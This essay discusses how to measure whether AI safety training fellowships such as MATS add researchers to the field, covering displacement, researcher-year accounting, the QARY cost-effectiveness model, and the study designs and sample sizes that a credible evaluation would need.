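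Suppose a market has 1,000 eligible job seekers and half of them are offered a place in the programme. Comparing the two halves, as an ordinary trial does, would suggest that the programme created 12.5 extra jobs. But compared with markets where nobody was offered a place, the half with offers gained 2 jobs and the other half lost 10.5. This supports the researchers' conclusion that the programme had very little net benefit, but it doesn't show that the programme destroyed jobs, because the 2.1-point loss in the half without offers is significant only at the 10% level.

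If displacement explains the losses, they should have been greatest where the most people had counselling. Crépon and colleagues could not detect such a pattern, perhaps because their sample was too small. However, displacement was stronger where graduates competed mainly with other graduates and in weak labour markets, which supports the explanation. J-PAL, a research network that specialises in randomised evaluations, reports a loss of 7.7 points in extremely competitive markets. Earlier studies disagree. A study of a British scheme for young unemployed people found no significant harm to others, while a study of a Danish scheme found hints of substantial harm.

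By twelve months the 2.5-point advantage had disappeared as well. The counselling seems to have helped some people find jobs a few months sooner, partly by taking jobs that other people would have got.

In the economists' model, displacement depends on how employers respond when more people search effectively for work. If employers create posts in proportion, nobody loses. If the number of posts is fixed, everything the beneficiaries gain comes from other job seekers. Most markets lie between these extremes, and a research field could be anywhere in the range. Counselling mainly helps people find jobs they could already do, whereas a course might teach someone to do a job that no other candidate could. But a small field has few employers and many applicants with similar training, and the French losses were largest under those conditions. An evaluator shouldn't apply the French percentages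 to a research course, but should take seriously the possibility that displacement cancels most of a measured gain.

### Researcher-years

Ryan Kidd of MATS says the fellowship's main aim is acceleration, which he defends as urgent. He thinks that, on a median forecast, artificial general intelligence (AI that can match people at most intellectual work) is only a few years away, so every cohort counts. If he is right, a researcher who starts a year sooner adds a year of work when it is most useful, and hiring more people later can't replace it. Someone who expects the field to have decades would value that year much less.

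Counting researcher-years puts conversions and accelerations on one scale. In the invented cohort of sixty, the course converted five people, and another 40 would have entered the field anyway. Suppose the five each stay for eight years, and the 40 arrive six months early on average:

Conversions: 5 × 8 = 40 researcher-years

Acceleration: 40 × 0.5 = 20 researcher-years

A count of conversions would miss a third of the total of 60. Sixteen people arriving six months early add as much as one conversion, but selective courses probably have many more people to accelerate than to convert.

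The figure of 20 depends on when people leave the field. If someone starts six months early and retires on the same date as she would have otherwise, she adds six months of research. If she stays for eight years regardless of when she starts, the course only moves those eight years earlier, and the total number of researcher-years doesn't change.

Kidd's argument implies that earlier years should count for more. In 2023 the Center for AI Safety, a research and field-building nonprofit, assumed that research loses 20% of its value for each year of delay. At that rate, the value today of working from now until year T is

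(1 − 0.8^T) / 0.223

where 0.223 is −ln 0.8. Eight years of work are then worth 3.7 years of work done today, so if everyone starts straight after the course, the five conversions are worth 18.6. An extra half-year at the beginning is worth 0.47, so the 40 accelerations are worth 18.9. The two benefits are now about equal. Even if the 40 people also leave six months early, bringing their work forward is worth about 16. Whether acceleration is a minor benefit of a course or its main one therefore depends heavily on how urgent the work is.

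All these totals assume that every post the alumni fill would otherwise have been empty. The table drops that assumption. It uses undiscounted years and assumes that the people the alumni displace are equally good and leave the field.

| Share of the alumni's added time in posts that would have been empty | From conversions | From acceleration | Total researcher-years |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 40 | 20 | 60 |
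| Half | 20 | 10 | 30 |
| A tenth | 4 | 2 | 6 |
| None (the number of posts is fixed and all are filled) | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Displacement reduces the gain from acceleration as much as the gain from conversion, because an alumna who starts six months early in a post that would have been filled anyway only keeps someone else out of it for those six months. Some gain remains even in the last row if the alumni are better researchers than the people they displace. A 10% advantage over the 60 researcher-years would add the equivalent of 6 researcher-years.

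### Shortages of researchers and of posts

Which row is realistic for AI safety depends on whether its organisations have more jobs than good candidates. Thomas-Walters says she has seen no public test of this. Interviews with employers suggest the answer differs for junior and senior researchers.

In the last quarter of 2025, MATS Research interviewed 23 hiring managers, research leads and funders. They said many talented junior researchers were trying to enter the field, but organisations didn't have enough senior people to supervise them. Even organisations with money to spare can't take on more juniors than their senior staff can mentor, so they hire people who need little supervision. Some larger organisations had the capacity to grow, but internal headcount limits stopped them.

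The report describes itself as a synthesis of impressions rather than a quantitative study. MATS also has a financial interest in the subject, because it asks donors to fund its fellowship. But the reported shortage of places for junior researchers is more believable because it is an awkward finding for an organisation that trains them.

Weronika Żurek, who reviewed published material on hiring in the field in April 2026, reached a similar view of technical research. She estimates that 2,000 to 2,500 fellows will graduate from research programmes in 2026. If 80% of them went to work in AI safety, as MATS reports for its older alumni, the field would need room for 1,600 to 2,000 more people in a year. The real number would be lower, since some people attend more than one fellowship and Żurek gives several reasons why other programmes might place fewer alumni than MATS. She knew of no good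 estimate of the field's size more recent than 2023, so the share of these graduates it could absorb is unknown. Her review relies heavily on material from MATS and Kidd, so it does not independently confirm the interviews.

Outside research, she found that employers struggle to hire experienced operations staff, and she found very little public information about policy posts. Organisations may receive hundreds of applications for a vacancy (one reported 670 for a special-projects job) and still leave it open for months. This can happen if few applicants can do the work without close supervision.

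Some funders favor more fellowships because able people want to enter the field but lack training and contacts, employers want people who can contribute immediately, and a few months of training is short compared with a career. That is reasonable if a few months are enough. But some of the employers MATS interviewed said that three-month projects are often too short even to show whether a fellow can work independently. A fellowship can't supply years of experience, though it can find people who are nearly ready.

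Displacement is therefore likely to be high when an alumna competes for a junior research post. If supervision is scarce, adding another capable junior mostly changes who receives it. An alumna who can lead a project or manage other researchers is more likely to fill a post that would have stayed empty, and she may make it possible to hire the juniors she supervises. By that reasoning, a course that moved five experienced managers into the field could add more to it than one that moved in twenty recent graduates, even though the second would report four times as many career changes.

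The balance could also change during the eight years assumed for each conversion. The organisations MATS interviewed expect AI systems to take over more junior technical work. Within two to five years, these organisations expect to need fewer people for that work and more people with good judgement about what to research.

### Screening, matching and new organisations

A course can help a field even if all its alumni would have entered anyway. Employers need to know who can do research, and they told MATS Research that the most useful evidence is having worked with someone directly or a strong endorsement from a trusted colleague. A fellowship lets a mentor watch a candidate for months and then describe the candidate to employers. Admitting people who were already likely to succeed is a selection effect when measuring what participants gained, but it can also save employers screening time.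 An employer who spent five minutes on each of 670 applications would need about 56 hours before the first interview.

If each of the 45 hypothetical alumni in the field saves her employer 60 hours of senior staff time, the total is 2,700 hours, or about 1.4 working years. This is much less than the 60 researcher-years, but the saving remains even when the number of posts is fixed, and it frees the people whose time is scarcest. Avoiding a bad hire could be worth much more.

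An evaluator should weigh this against the time that mentors, admissions staff and unsuccessful applicants spend. Courses may also be an inefficient way to screen people. Some employers suggested four-week work trials, which could assess four or five times as many candidates but would produce less research. If employers start to require a fellowship, equally good people without one will find it harder to get hired, which is another case of displacement.

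Courses can also steer people towards more suitable jobs. A former head of operations might enter AI safety as a junior researcher because research fellowships are the most visible way in. If a course instead introduces her to an organisation that has spent months looking for someone to run it, she fills that post and leaves the research job to someone else. The number of alumni working in the field would be the same either way.

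If posts are scarce, new organisations matter more than either of these benefits because they create posts. MATS reports that about 10% of its alumni from before 2025 have founded AI safety organisations. But new posts need money and supervisors. If a new organisation hires ten people with a grant that would otherwise have paid for ten researchers elsewhere, the field is no larger. It does grow if the founder attracts new money or can supervise people whom existing organisations had no capacity to train.

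### Apollo Research as a single case

Marius Hobbhahn's statement that Apollo Research would not exist without MATS is a counterfactual claim about a single event, so no comparison group can test it. An evaluator can still ask exactly what it means and what evidence would count against it.

On a narrow reading, the claim is that this organisation, with these founders and at about this time, would not have formed without MATS. Hobbhahn is a good witness to that, because a founder knows where he met his colleagues, when he first had the idea and what made it seem possible. Dated records could support or contradict him. The claim would be much weaker if he had been recruiting co-founders or drafting a grant application before he joined MATS. Evidence that the founders met during the fellowship and had separate plans until then would make it much stronger, especially if each of them independently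 gave the same account.

For the growth of the field, the important claim is the broader one that nobody else would have done similar work, and Hobbhahn can't observe that. Without Apollo, its staff might have joined other safety organisations, its funders might have backed another team, and another group might have started on the same problems a year later. Jesse Hoogland allowed for this when he said that something like his research agenda would probably have appeared anyway.

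The founder's statement can be true whether the organisation added few researchers to the field or many. Suppose it employs 20 people, 15 of whom would otherwise have held safety posts elsewhere. If nobody filled those posts, the organisation added five researchers to the field. If suitable people from outside the field filled them, it added all 20.

Credit is also hard to add up, because an organisation might have needed a funder, a co-founder and a fellowship, and would not exist if any one had been missing. If each is credited with all 20 posts, the total comes to 60. A funder deciding whether to keep one fellowship open can reasonably use the whole difference that fellowship made, but can't add that figure to those for the other contributors.

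Despite these problems, an evaluator shouldn't dismiss single cases. Someone who has helped select participants for ML4Good's bootcamps replied to Thomas-Walters that a programme is run mostly for its three best participants, who often have more impact than the other twelve combined. If so, a cohort average or an estimate at the admission cutoff could miss most of the value. Thomas-Walters answered that the most impressive applicants are also the most likely to enter the field by themselves, so they may achieve a lot even though the course contributed little to it. Both could be right about different people. Hobbhahn's testimony is fairly good evidence that MATS contributed something important to one organisation, but it doesn't show how often that happens, because MATS would naturally quote its best case.

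### The Center for AI Safety's 2023 model

In 2023 the Center for AI Safety tried to combine several of these considerations in one calculation. It compared four student programmes: the Atlas Fellowship, a ten-day programme for high-school students; MLSS, the Center's own discontinued summer course in machine-learning safety; a student group at a top university; and stipends for undergraduate research.

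It measured benefits in quality-adjusted research years, or QARYs. One QARY is a year of full-time work, done now, by a research scientist of average ability at her most productive. The work has to be as relevant to safety as research on adversarial robustness, which makes AI systems harder to fool with deliberately misleading inputs. For each participant, the model multiplies several quantities and adds up the result over 60 years:

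QARYs = role × ability × ∫ (research time × relevance × productivity × time discount × chance of still working in AI) dt

A scientist's role counts as 1, a professor's as 10, and an engineer's or doctoral student's as 0.1. The benefit of a programme is its participants' expected QARYs with the programme minus their expected QARYs without it.

| Programme | QARYs per $1 million | Net QARYs | Cost |
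|---|---|---|---|
| Undergraduate stipends | 340 | 17 | $50,000 |
| Funding a talented scientist for one year | 170 | 84 | $500,000 |
| Student group | 140 | 50 | $350,000 |
| MLSS | 19 | 6.4 | $330,000 |
| Atlas Fellowship | 4.7 | 43 | $9 million |

The Center's introductory example shows where the counterfactual enters. A programme spends $200,000 on ten undergraduates, each with a 2% chance of becoming a research scientist. Those who do will work for 58 years. With the programme, they choose research with a relevance of 1. Without it, they are just as likely to become scientists, but their research has a relevance of 0:

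10 × 0.02 × 58 × (1 − 0) = 11.6 QARYs, or 58 per $1 million

The estimated benefit depends heavily on that zero, which assumes that no participant would have done any safety research without the programme, so everyone who becomes a safety researcher counts as a conversion. If half of their safety research would have happened anyway, the relevance without the programme is 0.5 and the result falls to 29 per $1 million. If the share were 89%, as in the invented cohort, the result would fall to about 6.

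The full model uses more detailed estimates of what participants would have researched without each programme, but its results are still very sensitive to those estimates. The Center found that two plausible sets of assumptions about how relevant people's research would be, and how likely a programme was to change it, could produce final results that differed by a factor of a thousand. Large changes to costs, job prospects and the relative value of different roles changed the results by less than a factor of about three. The exception was the discount rate, which had a big effect on the totals but usually didn't change the ranking of the programmes.

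The Center described most of these inputs as first-pass guesses, many of them second-hand, and published the model as a starting point for discussion. The organisers of the Atlas Fellowship had been too busy to help, so the Center leaned towards optimism where it was unsure about the fellowship.

The calculation also omits displacement. It compares participants' research with and without a programme, but leaves out the research that other people would have done in the posts participants took. Where posts are scarce, this makes every figure for the student programmes too high, though not necessarily by the same proportion.

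Even the comparison between stipends and direct funding is fragile. If half of the stipends' estimated benefit would have happened anyway or came from displacing other people, their estimate would fall from 340 QARYs per $1 million to 170, the same as for paying a talented scientist for a year. The scientist's figure also depends on a counterfactual, because the model assumes that without the money she would have spent the year on research irrelevant to safety.

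## Running a credible study of an alignment programme

Laura Thomas-Walters audited 17 AI safety programmes in 2026 and found that none had published a comparison group. None reported following up rejected applicants, matching participants with similar outsiders or admitting people by lottery. Two gave a response rate for the survey behind their claims, two published caveats next to their headline figure, and one gave a full cost per outcome. None had chosen its outcome measures before a cohort began.

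Thomas-Walters is an evaluation specialist, new to AI safety, with no stake in any of the programmes. She used AI tools to search for published claims, then checked every figure against the live page. Checking figures would not reveal documents the search had missed, which matters because her main finding is a lack of comparison groups. However, staff from MATS and ML4Good commented on her post, and nobody in the discussion named a comparison group she had overlooked. Impact Academy's comparison with rejected applicants doesn't contradict her count, because its Future Academy was not one of the 17 programmes she reviewed.

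Two details need correcting. She gives the size of a MATS cohort as 60, about half the current number. She also writes that every programme rejects a large majority of its applicants, but BlueDot offered places to 342 of 450 applicants in 2022. A study of a programme that rejects so few people would not have many near-misses to follow.

The audit covers what programmes publish, which may be less than their funders know. A MATS staff member replied that Coefficient Giving, a large funder of AI safety work formerly called Open Philanthropy, had investigated MATS's impact in detail several times but never shared these internal investigations. Hazell (2025), in *Why I'm excited about AI safety talent development initiatives*, writes that as a grantmaker there he was surprised by how high the returns looked once he examined the numbers. Another commenter objected that choosing the best available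 grant is a different task from measuring what a programme caused. Without the documents, outsiders can't tell whether the investigations compared participants with people who didn't take part. Coefficient Giving reviewed a separate portfolio, its grants for careers programmes, and noted that applicants vary widely in how they monitor their outcomes. It said it was considering a project to set clearer standards.

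Funders may partly explain the gap. AI Safety Camp, which runs on $60,000 to $300,000 a year, is the only one of the 17 to have commissioned an outside assessment and published it in full. The MATS staff member thought that the camp did this because its fundraising was going badly, and that better-funded programmes had no strong incentive to do the same. If so, funders could create that incentive by making a comparison group a condition of large grants.

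### From the application form to the follow-up

The study has to start before anyone reads an application, because organisers can only measure prior commitment without the admission decision affecting the answers while applicants don't know whether they have a place. MATS already asks about prior commitment on its application form. Its *Do AI-safety engagement signals predict ranking?* lists three measures from the form for the tenth cohort, which began in summer 2026: how closely an applicant's ranking of AI risks matched a reference ordering, which courses and organisations they had been involved with, and how long they had been engaged with AI safety.

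How long an applicant has been engaged is probably the most useful of these to an evaluator, but applicants answered in free text. According to MATS's *Do additional Stage-2 signals add value over the composite?*, only 470 of the 791 applicants who reached the final stage on the main track gave usable answers. A required multiple-choice question would fix that. The same analysis found that the number of an applicant's AI safety activities did not help predict whether mentors would choose her. A study should still ask about these activities, because mentors may ignore commitment even if it largely determines who would enter the field without the course. Organisers should also ask for the forecasts described earlier.

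Next, the organisers fix the outcomes and the analysis. Thomas-Walters suggests full-time work on AI safety 18 months after the admission decision as the main outcome, with publications as a secondary one. Counting from the decision gives admitted and rejected applicants the same amount of time. The plan has to settle in advance whether awkward cases count, such as a second fellowship or a job at an AI company outside its safety team.

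The plan should also exclude outcomes that the organisers control. In a discussion of its introductory fellowship, Yale EA, a student effective altruism group, could recall perhaps three rejected applicants who later became involved in the group, and all of them had reapplied and completed the fellowship. That could be because the course had a strong effect, or because rejected students felt unwelcome in the group. Getting a job in AI safety is a better outcome because many employers offer such jobs, though the plan should count jobs at the programme itself separately.

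For programmes like MATS that mainly aim to get people into the field sooner, the study plan should include recording the date each person starts their first job in the field. A single check at 18 months can't distinguish people who would have entered the field later anyway from people who wouldn't have entered it without the programme.

Organisers should post the plan publicly, with a timestamp, before anyone links scores to careers. This matters most for studies of past cohorts. One commenter on the audit pointed out that a programme's organisers could run the analysis privately and share the data only if they liked the result. They could remove most of that temptation by giving the data to an outside analyst and promising to publish whatever she finds.

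Organisers should save every reviewer's marks, the cutoff and the reason for each exception on the day they decide, because these are hard to reconstruct afterwards. For example, MATS's *Did the special-advance pathways add value?* gives the score cutoff as 0.00, on a scale from 0 to 4, yet describes a group averaging 2.12 as clearly below it. If language models grade the applications, as they did for this cohort, organisers should also save the model version and its instructions.

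Applicants supplied their details to be considered for a place, not to have their careers studied. Thomas-Walters says a programme needs either fresh consent from past applicants or a legitimate-interests assessment, a written case that the reason for using the data outweighs the intrusion. Either way, analysts should work without names and should not report on any individual. Rejected applicants who have left the field are probably the least likely to reply to a request for consent, which would make the course look less effective than it was. A consent box on future application forms avoids this, provided that ticking it does not affect admission.

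Eighteen months after the admissions decision, a searcher looks up every admitted applicant and near-miss in public records. Starting from the applicant list avoids the main weakness of *Where do AI Safety Fellows go?*, which could include only people who mentioned a fellowship on LinkedIn. The searcher should spend equal effort on both groups, report how many people in each could not be found, and record any other fellowships that applicants attended. In the LinkedIn dataset, 21.5% of fellows had done at least one other fellowship, and the figure could well be higher among near-misses who still wanted a place.

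Animal Advocacy Careers, a charity in a neighbouring field, has already tried much of this. Its *Evidence from two studies of EA careers advice interventions* describes two preregistered randomised trials, one of an online course and one of one-hour advice calls. The charity randomised 321 applicants for the course and 134 for the calls, and surveyed them six months after they applied. A smaller share of the control group than of the invited applicants completed the surveys, so the groups who answered were no longer comparable. The charity therefore also compared people's roles on LinkedIn 7.5 to 13 months after they applied. It found the results promising, but called this evidence subjective and the follow-up probably too short for most people to have acted on new plans. Rethink Priorities, a research organisation, reanalysed the data with other methods and found effects of similar size,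 but none was statistically significant.

The last step is to decide which jobs count as alignment work, without knowing who attended the fellowship. LinkedIn profiles reveal attendance, so an assistant should copy out each person's job title, employer, duties and dates, leave out the fellowship, and give only those details to two people who classify the jobs separately. Suppose each group has 100 people, 15 of whom have ambiguous jobs. Someone who knows who attended might count 12 of these jobs as alignment work among the fellows but 6 among the near-misses, which would create a false effect of 6 percentage points.

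### Testing the design on MATS's tenth cohort

Thomas-Walters proposes a regression discontinuity, which looks for a jump in outcomes at the admission cutoff. MATS is the obvious place to try it, because it has a numerical score and far more applicants than places. MATS's *How many applicants made it to each stage?* gives the numbers for the tenth cohort:

| Stage | Applicants |
|---|---|
| Applied | 2,203 |
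| Passed a first screen by a language model | 1,991 |
| Reached the final stage | 804 |
| On at least one mentor's ranked list | 189 |
| Received an offer | 126 |
| Waitlisted | 63 |

On the empirical track, which 1,683 people selected, MATS planned to advance about 600 according to a composite score:

composite = 0.50 × research skills + 0.35 × technical skills + 0.15 × soft skills

The technical part of the score is 50% machine-learning engineering, 30% software engineering and 20% mathematics. MATS also multiplied the research mark by 1, 0.85 or 0.60, depending on how close the applicant's experience was to the research they were applying to do. Suppose two applicants each have 3 for research, 2.5 for technical skills and 3 for soft skills. The one with directly relevant experience scores 2.83, and the one from a distant field scores 2.23. The average score in the final stage was 2.46.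 The score therefore favours people who are already close to the field, who are probably also the most likely to enter it without MATS.

The cutoff was supposed to be sharp, with only the top 600 or so advancing, but MATS's *Does the composite score predict stream rankings?* shows that many people below it advanced by other routes.

| Empirical applicants, by score | Reached the final stage | On at least one mentor's list |
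|---|---|---|
| Lowest fifth | 16% | 0.9% |
| Second fifth | 30% | 2.7% |
| Third fifth | 31% | 3.0% |
| Fourth fifth | 58% | 8.4% |
| Highest fifth | 99.7% | 28.7% |

About 260 of the 791 people who reached the final stage came from the lowest three fifths. Some had done very well on a coding test, and others had a recommendation for a particular mentor's group. Applicants could also choose several tracks, so some with a low empirical score may have advanced through another track. An evaluator can handle these exceptions with a fuzzy regression discontinuity design, as Dobbie and Fryer did for Teach For America.

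The more serious problem is that advancing past the cutoff rarely led to a place. The 600th applicant falls in the fourth quintile, where mentors listed about 28 of the 194 people who reached the final stage, or 14%. About two thirds of listed applicants received offers, so an applicant who only just advanced had roughly a 10% chance of an offer. If attending MATS raised the chance of entering the field by 20 percentage points, the share of applicants entering the field would rise by only about 2 points at the cutoff, and exceptions to the cutoff would make that difference even smaller.

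MATS's *How does composite percentile predict outcomes in detail?* gives a similar figure, with mentors listing 13% of the lowest-scoring fifth of those in the final stage. But its other figures are erratic. Mentors listed 30% of people in the third tenth by score, 2% in the fourth and 28% in the fifth, which is very unlikely to be due to chance. MATS should check these records before anyone bases a study on them.

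A small jump in admission also magnifies other errors. People who advanced could meet mentors through interviews and work tests, which might encourage them even if they got no offer. If that contact raised the share entering the field by 1 point, the evaluator would divide that 1 point by the 10% jump in offers and report an effect of 10 points.

Mentors' choices changed admission far more, but they don't provide one cutoff for the whole cohort, because about 100 mentors took part and each group ranked its own applicants by its own standards. According to MATS (2026), an overview of these analyses, groups studying the inner workings of models weighted mathematics and research skills heavily, while groups working on AI control cared more about software engineering. The same applicant could be first on one list and absent from another. The composite score is a poor guide to these decisions.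 If you picked one listed and one unlisted applicant from the final stage at random, the listed one would have the higher score about 68% of the time, compared with 50% for a useless score.

An evaluator could compare all 126 people who got offers with the 63 on the waiting list, since a mentor had judged everyone in both groups good enough to rank. A more complicated method would combine the mentors' lists by measuring how far each person was from the last offer on their list. But with about 120 places among 100 mentors, most lists would have only one or two people with offers.

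This comparison still includes some selection, because mentors made offers to the people they preferred. The evaluator should adjust for commitment and the composite score, then test whether those with offers were doing more AI safety work a year earlier. She should group people by their original decision, even if they later came off the waiting list. She also needs to trace later applications, because waitlisted people have good reason to try again. MATS asks applicants whether they have applied before but not when, so she would have to match names across rounds.

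### How many people a study needs

Statistical power is the chance that a study detects an effect of a given size if the effect exists. Evaluators usually aim for 80% power and a 5% significance level, meaning a one-in-twenty risk of reporting a difference when there is none. If p₁ and p₂ are the shares of the two groups who enter the field, and p̄ is their average, the number of people needed in each group is

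n = [1.96 × √(2p̄(1 − p̄)) + 0.84 × √(p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂))]² / (p₁ − p₂)²

The 1.96 comes from the significance level and the 0.84 from the power. For 75% of attendees against 65% of the comparison group, p̄ is 0.70:

n = [1.96 × 0.648 + 0.84 × 0.644]² / 0.10² = 3.28 / 0.01 = 328, or about 330 people per group

A regression discontinuity needs more people than a simple comparison of averages. It relies on the value of a fitted line at the cutoff, where the line ends, and the end of a fitted line is less certain than its middle. If scores are spread evenly across the bandwidth and the evaluator fits a separate line on each side, the variance of the estimated jump is four times that of a simple difference in averages. She therefore needs about four times as many people for the same precision, all with scores close enough to the cutoff to use.

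| Share with the outcome, attendees and comparison group | People per group, simple comparison | People per side, regression discontinuity |
|---|---|---|
| 60% and 40% | 97 | 390 |
| 75% and 65% | 330 | 1,300 |
| 75% and 66.7% (the invented cohort of sixty) | 470 | 1,900 |
| 10% and 5% (a rare outcome, such as founding an organisation) | 435 | 1,700 |
| 42% and 40% (a 2-point jump, as at MATS's score cutoff) | 9,500 | 38,000 |

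When about half of the people studied enter the field, a study with 30 people in each group can reliably detect only differences of about 36 percentage points or more. A course of ARENA's size would have to raise entry from 32% to 68% to have an 80% chance of a significant result in one round. Even if ARENA could use all 30 participants in a regression discontinuity, it would need more than forty rounds to reach the 1,300 participants required. Using the composite cutoff at MATS is not feasible because it would take 38,000 people on each side (last row of the table), far more than a fellowship with 2,200 applicants a round could collect.

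The comparison between offers and the waiting list is more realistic. With groups of 126 and 63 and rates around 70%, one round could detect a difference of about 20 percentage points. Four rounds of that size would have roughly an 80% chance of detecting a difference between 75% and 65%. These figures assume that the evaluator finds everybody, everyone with an offer attends and nobody on the waiting list gets in later. If only 80% of the people with offers attended and 10% of those on the waiting list got in later, the 10-point difference would shrink to 7 points and the study would need more than twice as many people.

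A small study that finds no significant difference doesn't show that the course failed. Suppose one MATS round produced a difference of 5 points, with a 95% confidence interval from about −9 to 19. The course could then be harmful or very good. A commenter on the audit suggested equivalence tests, which check whether the data rule out every effect large enough to matter. The data from this round would not rule them all out. The evaluator should publish the interval anyway, so that others can combine it with later results.

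### Pooling several programmes

Most programmes are too small to study alone, so Thomas-Walters recommends pooling them. If ten programmes each contributed 30 admitted applicants and 30 near-misses, the study would have 300 people in each group, close to the number needed to detect a 10-point effect. One programme of that size would need ten rounds to reach the same number.

The evaluator must compare attendees with rejected applicants within each programme and round before averaging the results. Pooling all attendees and all rejected applicants across programmes can show an effect where none exists. Suppose programme A admits 90 of 100 applicants, and 80% of its applicants enter the field whether or not they attend. Programme B admits 10 of 100, and 30% of its applicants enter either way. Across both programmes, 75% of attendees enter the field compared with 35% of rejected applicants, because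 most attendees come from A and most rejected applicants from B. Within each programme, the two groups enter at the same rate.

Some people also take part in more than one programme. *Where do AI Safety Fellows go?* found 13 people who had moved directly between MATS and SPAR, a larger part-time remote programme, and 7 who had moved between MATS and ARENA. Someone who narrowly missed a place at one programme may be a fellow at another, so the pooled study needs a shared identifier for each person that hides their name from the analyst. Kairos, an organisation in the audit, is building a consent-based database of participants and job applicants that could help.

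A funder could learn from a pooled average whether such programmes tend to work, but not which ones do. Someone in the thread *the bar at MATS has raised every program for 4 years now* suggests following several programmes' participants over time to compare their outcomes. Unless such a study also followed each programme's near-miss applicants, it would mostly favour whichever programme had attracted the strongest applicants. With that comparison, the evaluator could at least see whether effects varied more than chance would explain, though she would need a much larger sample to rank the programmes.

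### Objections from people who run the programmes

There is some support from MATS for the ML4Good selector's objection that a comparison near the cutoff misses the few fellows who matter most. In a retrospective on its summer 2023 programme, MATS wrote that the top one to five scholars plausibly accounted for most of the programme's impact. A lottery across the whole shortlist would include such people, but detecting an effect on an outcome as rare as founding an organisation would take hundreds of people in each group.

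However, panels may not recognise these people in advance. MATS's *What application features predict mentor-eval scores?* reports that, in three cohorts of 55 to 67 people, information from applications explained between 8% and 34% of the variation in mentors' later ratings of fellows. Thomas-Walters cites a senior researcher who rated 60 junior researchers. The two who did best had first seemed "somewhat above average" and "below average". The ML4Good selector could not recall anyone from the lowest-rated tenth of a cohort finishing in its top tenth, but a tenth of a cohort of about 15 is only one or two people. Some future stars are therefore probably close to the cutoff, where a study can include them.

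Kidd of MATS says that mentors volunteer their time, that the best of them will work only with people they have chosen, and that MATS can't make them do otherwise. A study of past applicants avoids this difficulty because it requires nothing from mentors. For a future round, MATS could copy the Polish mentoring trial, in which each mentor named two acceptable applicants and the researchers chose one at random. Some mentors would have more acceptable candidates than places. For winter 2024–25, MATS received applications from 87 prospective mentors who together wanted 223 scholars, when it expected to have room for 80. If 60 mentors agreed to random selection, one round could detect a difference of about 25 points, and six such rounds together could detect a difference of about 10.

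Kidd also fears that results would come too late, because he considers the work so urgent. He thinks a programme's most important outputs take 6 to 18 months to appear, and the tenth cohort's main result would not be available until late 2027. But MATS already holds application data going back to its sixth cohort, and the earliest of those applicants passed the 18-month mark some time ago. As Thomas-Walters replied, urgency is a reason to study past cohorts, since this delays nothing and makes no cohort worse. As a shortcut, Kidd suggests asking experts to rate fellows' research at the end of the programme. Those ratings could help MATS improve its teaching, but they can't measure the effect of attending, because near-misses have no end-of-programme research to rate.

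Others object that a lottery is unfair to a strong applicant who loses, perhaps at a critical point in her career. Animal Advocacy Careers, which assigned half of its applicants to receive nothing, said it would not do so again. The objection is strongest when organisers could have served everybody. When there are too few places, a draw among applicants whom reviewers can't reliably tell apart is no less fair than choosing by small differences in their scores. Organisers can admit the clear favourites first, explain the rules before people apply, and, as one commenter proposed, give those who lose the draw a certificate saying that they qualified.

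Organisers could also promise the losers a place in the next round. That would be kinder, but once the losers had attended, the comparison could no longer show whether the course had any lasting effect.

Some programmes admit everyone who meets an absolute standard, as long as there is room, so they can't run a lottery among qualified applicants. The ML4Good selector described running a bootcamp for the 15 people who met the standard, when it could have taken 25. Organisers can still compare applicants just above and just below the standard if the panel gives numerical scores and sets the standard before seeing the scores. They could also fill the ten empty places by lottery from the twenty people who came closest to qualifying, without taking a place from anyone who qualified. This trial would measure the effect on people whom the programme normally rejects, which organisers need to know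 before lowering the standard.

Evaluators can still compare applicants on either side of a cutoff when scores are noisy, because the noise makes those applicants more alike. Even a meaningless score would work if the panel followed it strictly, since it would amount to a lottery. Inconsistent scoring causes trouble when organisers combine scores from different reviewers or rounds. Someone who manages technical hiring described a panel whose members had used different criteria without noticing, because the disagreement didn't show in the final score. If two people scored the same sample of applications, such differences would show up, and the evaluator could then compare applicants only with others who had the same reviewers.

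### Choosing a design by programme size

The table matches study designs to the number of people a programme admits each year. The last column assumes that about half of the people enter the field and that the study simply compares two equal groups rather than using a regression discontinuity.

| People admitted each year | Suitable design | Difference one year could detect |
|---|---|---|
| About 15, such as one LASR Labs cohort | Record commitment, trace every applicant and contribute the data to a pooled study | 49 points |
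| About 30, such as one ARENA round | The same, with a draw among borderline applicants when places are short | 36 points |
| About 120, such as one MATS cohort | Compare offers with the waiting list over several rounds, and let willing mentors name two candidates for each place | 18 points |
| About 330, such as BlueDot's 2022 course | Draw lots for places if enough people apply, or for who starts first if nearly everyone gets in | 11 points |

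A programme with 15 places should not pay for its own impact study, because even a complete success would be hard to distinguish from chance, but it can still keep good records cheaply. The largest courses can draw lots to decide who starts first, but this measures the course's effect only until the second group begins. Organisers who want to measure career changes should therefore leave at least a year between the two start dates.

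MATS is best placed to run the first such study. Without changing how it admits applicants, it could register a plan, clean up its old records and hire someone outside the organisation to trace the people who were offered a place or waitlisted for its sixth and seventh cohorts.
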